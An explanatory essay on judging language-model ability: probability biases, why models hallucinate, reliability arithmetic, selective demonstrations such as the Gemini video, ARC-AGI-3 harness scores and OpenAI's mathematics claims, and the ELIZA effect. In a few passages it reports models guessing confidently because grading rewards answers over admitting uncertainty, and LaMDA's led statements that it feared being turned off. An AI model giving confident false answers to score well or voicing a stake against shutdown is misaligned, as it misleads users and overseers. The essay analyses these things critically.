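The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But the model is a little unsure of the letters. Suppose the first factor is 4 times larger for "chanted" than for "changed", but the second is 10 times larger for "changed" (invented figures). The product is then 2.5 times larger for "changed". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" in a sentence about people's names.

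Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. Web users often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, while a shift of 12 is rare but no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large web corpus, and under 3% for every other shift. It sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, including one from *Hamlet*. Models process tokens rather than letters, but this is unlikely to explain the failures because they did well on a spelling test.

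McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them. Most of their prompts did not ask the models to show their working. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the team then tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did far better on rare tasks. Earlier models had struggled to form acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, but o1 got 99.9% of these right.

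Probability still influenced the new model, but less than before. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It sorted lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better with alphabetical order when the researchers chose words that all began with "i". It also generated more tokens when working out improbable answers. An easy test can therefore hide a bias that harder cases would reveal.

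A chatbot that can run code can avoid the problem with ciphers by writing a short decoding program, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. Code helps less when the improbable text is ordinary prose. A model summarising a contract with one unusual clause might shift that clause towards the usual wording, and the summary would still read well.

### Why models guess

A **hallucination** is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

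Some of their explanation concerns pretraining. It starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Imagine an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. We count a model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is how often it sorts the mixture wrongly. V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

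If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With one right date, 364 wrong ones and perfect calibration, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Guessing at random among 365 dates would give the same rate.

A language model's training data can indicate how many people's birthdays the model has never seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, she should expect about one in five of the next birds she sees to be a new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, because the share of facts it has seen once indicates how many it has never seen. Storage is a separate problem,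 since a model often needs many exposures to a fact to store it.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the corpus contains no errors and that the facts follow no pattern. Real corpora contain many errors, which should make models less accurate, but many real facts do follow patterns. For example, a person's nationality is easier to guess from their name than their birthday is.

A base model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it learned to say this only about as often as people do in the corpus, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know it. The formula doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a program that answered from a small database and declined every other question would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains for a general audience that no model will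 answer every question correctly, but that a model can decline when it is uncertain.

Post-training could teach models to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has had limited success because of how researchers grade tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, it earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so it scores higher if it always guesses. Of the ten popular tests the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

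They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint says 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure then expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2.

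Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often scores answers in the same right-or-wrong way, so it could encourage guessing during training as well as on tests. The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how large its effect is. Developers choose their own rewards, so they could penalise confident errors without waiting for the public tests to change, although their models might then rank lower. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both parts of the explanation and notes that the problem persists in the best models.

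Recent hallucination rates differ widely between models. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model answered wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not get right. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have since replaced all three.

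The 86% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that GPT-5.5 either got wrong or declined to answer. The same website puts the model's accuracy at 57%, so it answered about 37% of the whole test wrongly and declined about 6%. That is still roughly two false answers for every three correct ones. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

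### Average success and reliability

**Reliability** is how often a system succeeds on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. An average over many kinds of task can hide large differences between them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 54% on a well-known mathematics test, but from 27% to 74% on individual topics. The average also depends on what the test includes. The paper used internal features of a small Llama model to see which subjects ten common tests covered, and English Premier League football was among the most heavily represented.

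Success rates multiply over the steps of a task, as in Wang and colleagues' multi-step problems, so the chance of completing the whole task can fall quickly even when each step is likely to succeed. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a task with 20 independent steps only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the system needs about 99.5% per step.

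Real steps are rarely independent. An agent can do better than this calculation predicts if it runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the fault. But retrying may help less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way every time. Retrying helps when a system that is right 95% of the time makes occasional slips on all kinds of request, but not when it consistently fails on one kind that makes up 5% of requests.

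METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures reliability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives models mainly software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes.

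The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger than a constant failure rate would produce. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more short tasks, and completed more long ones, than it would have at a constant rate. The length of a task is only a rough guide to whether such a model can do it, and the 80% horizon is the relevant figure for someone who needs four successes out of five.

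METR moved to a new set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The same model's 50% horizon was longer on these tasks, at 5 hours 20 minutes, so figures from the two sets aren't directly comparable. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. That month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

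How often a model helps also depends on the people using it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

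The models could usually name the condition when they had the full description, so medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. People often left out important details, which a doctor would have asked about, and they didn't always accept a correct suggestion. Newer chatbots may be better at asking questions than the 2024 models in the trial, but a test that gives the model a complete description can't show whether they are.

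### Gaps that have closed and failures that remain

Language models have largely stopped making several errors that critics once used as standard examples. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds, while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues treat the miscount as a weakness of a particular model, not of language models in general. Models also mostly stopped failing at ciphers and odd acronyms once they could write out their working.

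Language models have improved the most at mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems assembled by Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). People who concluded from GPT-4's multiplication mistakes that text predictors would never be good at mathematics were wrong.

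These successes involve problems with definite answers, which developers can use to determine rewards in reinforcement learning. That probably explains much of the progress, although models also became larger and gained tools over the same period. Progress has been slower where a good answer is harder to score, or where the right response is to admit uncertainty or ask the user a question.

Working out causes is a less obvious weakness, because a program can check the answers. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests models on simple rule-governed systems. In one example, a bot handles changes to a piece of software. On the first day, it sends a change for review only if the tests pass and a reviewer approves. On the second day, it merges the change whatever happens. A model can get the sequence of events right by following the rules forwards, but to explain the sequence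 it must also recognise that the test results and the reviewer's approval both mattered on the first day and that neither did on the second.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, got 82.6% of steps right when it followed such systems forwards. On steps where at least one input was necessary, it identified the necessary inputs only 32.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.0% and 32.1% on the same two measures. In over 94% of the errors about causes, the models listed inputs that made no difference. The researchers counted responses their software couldn't read as wrong, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. Engineers need this kind of reasoning about causes when they trace a fault, and a list that includes unnecessary causes can still read like a careful diagnosis.

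Holzer and colleagues then trained small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on examples from the same kind of system. The larger ones closed much of the gap and sometimes matched or beat far bigger models. They kept their scores on general tests and improved on some of the hardest questions in other tests of causal reasoning. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from what developers have trained models to do, as the earlier weakness in mathematics did.

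## What a public demonstration can show

Companies usually introduce a new AI system with a **demonstration**, a performance that someone has chosen to show an audience. A company with a holiday-planning chatbot, for example, might publish one excellent itinerary. It would learn more from a **benchmark**, which uses a fixed method to score answers to a fixed set of requests. It could also run a **controlled trial**, in which some people plan a trip with the chatbot, others plan one without it, and researchers compare the results. Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice was such a trial. Once the chatbot is on sale, customers will make requests its designers never thought of.

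| Evidence | Who chooses the cases | What it can establish | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person showing the system | The system has done this at least once | The audience doesn't see the failures |
| Benchmark | The test's designers, in advance | A success rate on those cases | Real requests may differ from the test |
| Controlled trial | Researchers | Whether the system helps people | Trials are slow, so newer models often exist by the end |
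| Ordinary use | Users | How the system copes with what people really ask | Few people check or record the answers |

### The arithmetic of selection

A system that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10, by the pass@k formula). An audience that sees only the success can't distinguish this system from one that almost never fails. Even a system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of producing a success to show if its owner tries 100 times.

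A series of successes can also mislead, even if nobody has left anything out. Suppose a system completes twenty runs in a row without a mistake. A system that fails 14% of the time would do this about once in twenty such series (0.86^20 = 0.049), so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

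which is roughly 3/n. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, one needs about 300 clean runs, on tasks like those the system will face later.

One genuine success proves that the task is possible for the system, and sometimes that is enough. A correct proof of a theorem is still correct if the first 99 attempts failed, and other people can reuse it. Medical advice is different, because each patient needs a new answer and usually can't tell which answers are wrong.

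### From one performance to general ability

In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting the future of AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people judge a machine's competence from its performance, as they would a person's. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether people can eat it. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions. Exams with keystone questions depend on the same inference from performance to competence.

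Brooks's example is out of date, since a chatbot can now answer all his questions about frisbees. But it is still risky to infer a model's other abilities from the one it has shown, because they don't go together the way a person's do. GPT-3, for example, beat the average college applicant on analogies but failed at spelling a word backwards.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised a different inference, that an early success will lead to success at the whole task. He called this the **first-step fallacy** and credited the idea to the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to assume that a first result lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

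Some early demonstrations do lead to more capable systems. GPT-2, whose paragraphs were unsteady, led fairly directly to GPT-3. The scaling laws gave OpenAI a better reason to expect this than a few good paragraphs did, because they described a trend, which a single demonstration can't show.

### Selected and edited text

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, carried out typed English instructions in a simulated world of coloured blocks. In its best-known dialogue, the program asks which pyramid the user means, explains why it moved a cube, and builds a "steeple" after the user defines the word. The program really did these things, but Winograd explained in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the dialogue line by line. He said a question outside the dialogue had "some probability" of getting an answer if it was close enough in form and content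 to one in it. The pressure was to have something to demonstrate, so he had not tried to make a program he could hand to somebody else. Researchers who later tried to handle larger and less tidy situations found it much harder than the dialogue had suggested.

OpenAI's main example of GPT-2's writing in February 2019 was a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A person wrote the opening and the model continued it. The model named the species after its "distinctive horn" and then described the animals as four-horned. OpenAI labelled the story as the product of ten tries. It is unclear from the label whether the tenth try was the first good one or someone picked the best of ten.

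OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the researchers chose the samples by hand but believed them "not too unrepresentative". They estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. They also reported that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Readers couldn't check the estimate at first, because OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse. In May 2019, it published about 250,000 outputs for each model size and setting, so outsiders could examine text that nobody had picked. It released the full model that November.

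For its 2020 GPT-3 column, the Guardian combined the best parts of eight essays. A note under the column explained this, but the paper didn't publish the originals. Combining drafts can improve the result much more than choosing one. Suppose each essay has eight paragraphs, and each paragraph has a 30% chance of being good. A single essay will be good throughout about once in 15,000 times (0.3^8). An editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight essays will get a completely good column 62% of the time, if the paragraphs fit together. The column showed that GPT-3 could write good passages, but not that it could sustain an argument for a whole page.

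In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with LaMDA, a language model the company had not released. LaMDA's replies included statements that it was a person and that it was afraid of being turned off, and Lemoine believed it was sentient. He and a colleague had combined several chat sessions into one and edited their own questions for readability. They disclosed this and said they had not changed LaMDA's wording.

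The questions were a bigger problem than the editing. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A language model tends to continue in the direction a question suggests. The writer Janelle Shane showed this by asking GPT-3 similar questions about being a squirrel, and it described how exciting it was to run, jump and play all day. Even a complete, unedited transcript would therefore have been weak evidence about LaMDA, unless it included sessions in which Lemoine suggested the opposite. Google rejected his conclusion and dismissed him that July. Members of the public could not repeat his conversation because they had no access to the system.

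### Three launches that went wrong

In November 2022, Meta let anyone try Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, which it said could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and Meta closed the website after three days. Its researchers had published good benchmark results, including a score of 68.2% on recalling technical equations, against GPT-3's 49.0%. Those results could still be accurate, because recalling a known equation is a different task from writing an article on whatever a user suggests. The users had also selected their examples, so the demonstration did not show how often Galactica was wrong. But letting outsiders choose the questions exposed a fault that Meta's own examples had not.

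In February 2023, Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. The answer wrongly credited the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. After the press reported the error, the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Someone at Google had presumably picked the answer because it read well, but picking the best-written of several answers doesn't help avoid errors if the person choosing doesn't know the subject.

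Google's December 2023 video for Gemini was also misleading. It appeared to show the model watching a man draw a duck, following a ball under shuffled cups and talking to him about what he was doing. Google later explained that its staff had given Gemini still images from the footage along with written prompts. In the video's description, Google said only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. For the rock, paper, scissors scene, Gemini identified the game from three pictures and a written hint that it was a game, which is much easier than working it out from live video. The video misrepresented what Gemini could do in 2023, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the task was impossible. By 2025, Google offered a phone assistant that could talk about what was in view of the phone's camera.

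### Two scores for one model

Benchmarks avoid much of this selection, but a company can still choose which score to advertise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation that runs the test published two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

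The difference came from the **harness**, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

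| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each headline score is the best of six. The other Provider Adapter scores are nearly as high as the 99.9%, but scores under the Standard harness vary widely with the setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher headline score and described the model as saturating the test.

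Many people then compared 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the faulty comparison.

Both scores are correct. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, while someone who will use OpenAI's complete system may care more about the Provider Adapter result. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence.

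### Claims about mathematical problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", referring to questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had listed these as open because he didn't know about those papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Weil deleted it, and The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also criticized it. Finding an obscure paper is useful to a mathematician, but Weil's wording suggested that GPT-5 had produced new proofs rather than found existing ones.

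OpenAI handled its next major claim more carefully. When one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026, the company published the proof with remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom. Mathematicians accepted the result, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that they recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof had not credited.

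OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presents a selection of results from an early version of Astra. The company said each result cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten had worked, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

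On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted its next release, 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. This time it also said how many problems it had given the model, roughly 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By these figures, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. That success rate is low, but if most of the proofs are correct, they add up to a very large amount of new mathematics.

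The total would mean more if people could see the thousands of problems the model did not solve, which Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), some mathematicians suspect that the model proposed certain questions itself, because they were so specific. OpenAI did not answer a reporter's question about this. A 6% success rate on problems that people have tried for years to solve is much more impressive than the same rate on problems the model made up.

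An advisory group had recommended that OpenAI also publish its prompts and the amount of computation used. The company said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, but it released the prompts for only ten results. It told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat that claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

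### What a machine-checked proof settles

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. This is much better evidence than most demonstrations offer, since anyone can rerun the check and it doesn't matter how many attempts failed. For the other results, readers have to find mistakes themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used by the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These numbers don't give an error rate, because few people could have read more than a fraction of the manuscripts in that time.

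Lean can only check a statement that someone has written in its language. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all even numbers but mistakenly writes a statement about numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true of all of them. Lean will accept the proof, but it doesn't establish anything about even numbers in general. People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched for OpenAI's results.

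A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge made this kind of comparison for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had released the proof in September, and it solved one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The team found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The result may well be correct, but mathematicians who studied the paper could not assume that Lean had checked its argument.

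OpenAI's claim about another of the prize problems led to a dispute over what it had proved. On 26 October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while checking it, so other physicists couldn't read the proof for weeks. The committee then released the Lean code and later the manuscript. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which doesn't meet the official description of the prize problem without further properties. He writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but his objection about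 the prize is specific, and checking the Lean code can't resolve it because flawless code could still prove less than the announcement suggested.

The First Proof challenge removes one source of selection by fixing the problems in advance. Mathematicians set ten research questions that they had already solved. For the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten and shared its attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in the second round got six or seven of ten right. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With six successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 26% to 88%.

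### Demonstrations of failure

Critics also choose what to show. The best-known examples of GPT-3's mistakes come from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 article by two New York University professors, Marcus and Davis. They described someone with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong with it, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In other examples, it wrote about a lawyer going to court in a bathing suit and someone sawing a door in half to get a dining table through the doorway.

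Marcus and Davis printed six failures in their article and posted the complete list of their experiments online. Of its 157 examples, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They warned that these totals were essentially meaningless, because they had designed the questions to be difficult and had first tried them on a game that used a version of GPT-3, dropping those it answered reasonably. This was good disclosure, but far more people read the article than the list. OpenAI was partly responsible for the small sample, since it had not given the two professors access and a colleague had to run the prompts for them.

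The grape juice example also depends on how one reads the prompt. GPT-3 was a base model, and nobody had asked it whether the mixture was safe. A story that mentions a strange drink and a narrator who can't smell is quite likely to end in poisoning. When Marcus and Davis rewrote the prompt as a question with two possible answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". A guess would have been right half the time, so this single success proves little. Marcus and Davis replied to optimists that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a strong argument against relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one for their claim that it had learned only correlations between words.

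In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he asked twice more and got a sensible warning both times. GPT-3 also did better on two of Marcus and Davis's examples, and suggested serving dinner in the dining room. Some answers improved overnight. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 gave no definite answer one day and recommended the match the next. Smith concluded that OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors were correcting the answers by hand.

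OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit answers, and Smith accepted that he was wrong. The contractors had written and ranked answers to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI made its default model in late January, probably after Smith's first tests. Chance could explain some of the overnight changes, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model answers a question badly half the time, someone who asks it on Monday and again on Tuesday will see a bad answer followed by a good one in 25% of cases, even if nobody has changed anything. Another user put the campfire question to GPT-3 several times in a row and got different answers, one of which was that either a match or a bat would do.

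Current chatbots normally answer all these questions sensibly. The old failures were real, but they were specific to particular models and prompts. The original questions are now poor tests because people have discussed them widely online, and later models may have been trained on those discussions. New questions of the same kind would be better evidence.

A single failure proves only that a system doesn't always succeed. To claim that it can't do a task, a critic has to try many times and vary the wording. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3%, by the same arithmetic as for a series of successes. The system might still succeed with a different prompt or a better harness, as Astra's two scores illustrate.

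### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a demonstration, whether of success or failure, should give the exact version of the model, the date and everything the model received. That includes hints like the one in the Gemini prompts, earlier parts of the conversation, and any tools or software that helped it. They should also publish the original output next to any edited version and mention any change in speed.

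Developers who publish a demonstration should report how many tasks they tried and how many attempts they made, including failures. For a large release such as OpenAI's, this means listing the unsolved problems and explaining who proposed them and when. The costs they report should include failed attempts. If the demonstration depends on facts or proofs, readers need to know who checked them, what the checkers compared, and which parts nobody has checked.

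Some of this can be hard to publish, for example when a prompt contains private information. In that case, a company can let independent testers choose new tasks and report every result. Such access would also have let Marcus and Davis run a larger and less selective set of questions.

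## What people come to believe about systems that speak fluently

A demonstration matters mainly for what its audience concludes from it. People drew strong conclusions from typed conversations with computers more than fifty years before ChatGPT.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s and published a description of it in 1966. The program's replies came from a script, a list of keywords with rules for each. It had no training and no store of facts about the world. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions.

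ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and chose the one ranked highest in its script. It then tried to match the sentence to a pattern, such as "you" followed by "me", with any words before and between them. For "It seems that you hate me", a template put the word between the pronouns into the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The program also swapped pronouns, so "my boyfriend made me come here" came back as "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it wrote something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had saved.

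Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users imagined such reasons behind the program's replies, though there were none.

In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a 1976 book, he added that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is justified became known as the **ELIZA effect**, a term the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter helped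 popularise in the 1990s.

Weizenbaum's stories about ELIZA are weak evidence that its users were deluded. He did not report how many people were hard to convince that the program was not human, or what they said when he asked them. His secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she used it, may have thought that it understood her, but she may also have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who watched many people use ELIZA, found that some confided in it while knowing that it understood nothing.

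Experiments in the 1990s supported Turkle's reading. Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People rated it higher when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another computer or on paper, as if they were sparing its feelings. Yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. People can therefore treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. The habit may fade, since Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in a paper published in 2023 and did not find the effect, perhaps because desktop computers are no longer novel. Judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, who knew that one of their partners was a machine, usually identified ELIZA correctly.

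### Mind, ability and accuracy

Someone using a chatbot may believe that it has a mind, that it is good at a certain kind of task, or that the answer on the screen is right. Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient is an example of the first. A person who thinks a chatbot is a mindless program may still trust it to do her taxes, yet doubt a particular figure it gives her.

In an experiment with 410 people, published in 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming tested how beliefs about a language model's mind relate to trust in it. Participants rated how far the model had various mental states, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. Those who rated its intelligence highly took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as feelings, took slightly less. The experiment found strong evidence against a positive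 link between believing a model is conscious and trusting it. These results are correlations, so they don't show that changing people's beliefs about a model would change their trust in it, but they do mean researchers can't measure trust by asking about consciousness.

Trust in an answer has several parts. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which they say researchers often conflate. A user may suspect that an answer is wrong, check it against another source, or use it in a decision. Someone in a hurry can be sceptical of an answer and still rely on it without checking.

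### Attributing a mind

In an earlier survey, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have experiences. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility. That figure counts everyone who answered above the lowest point on the scale, including people who thought it very unlikely, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious. More frequent users gave higher ratings. Regular use might make a system seem more conscious, or people who already see it that way might enjoy using it more.

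In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short video could change what people believe about language models. In November 2024, they assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models had each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things and getting tired.

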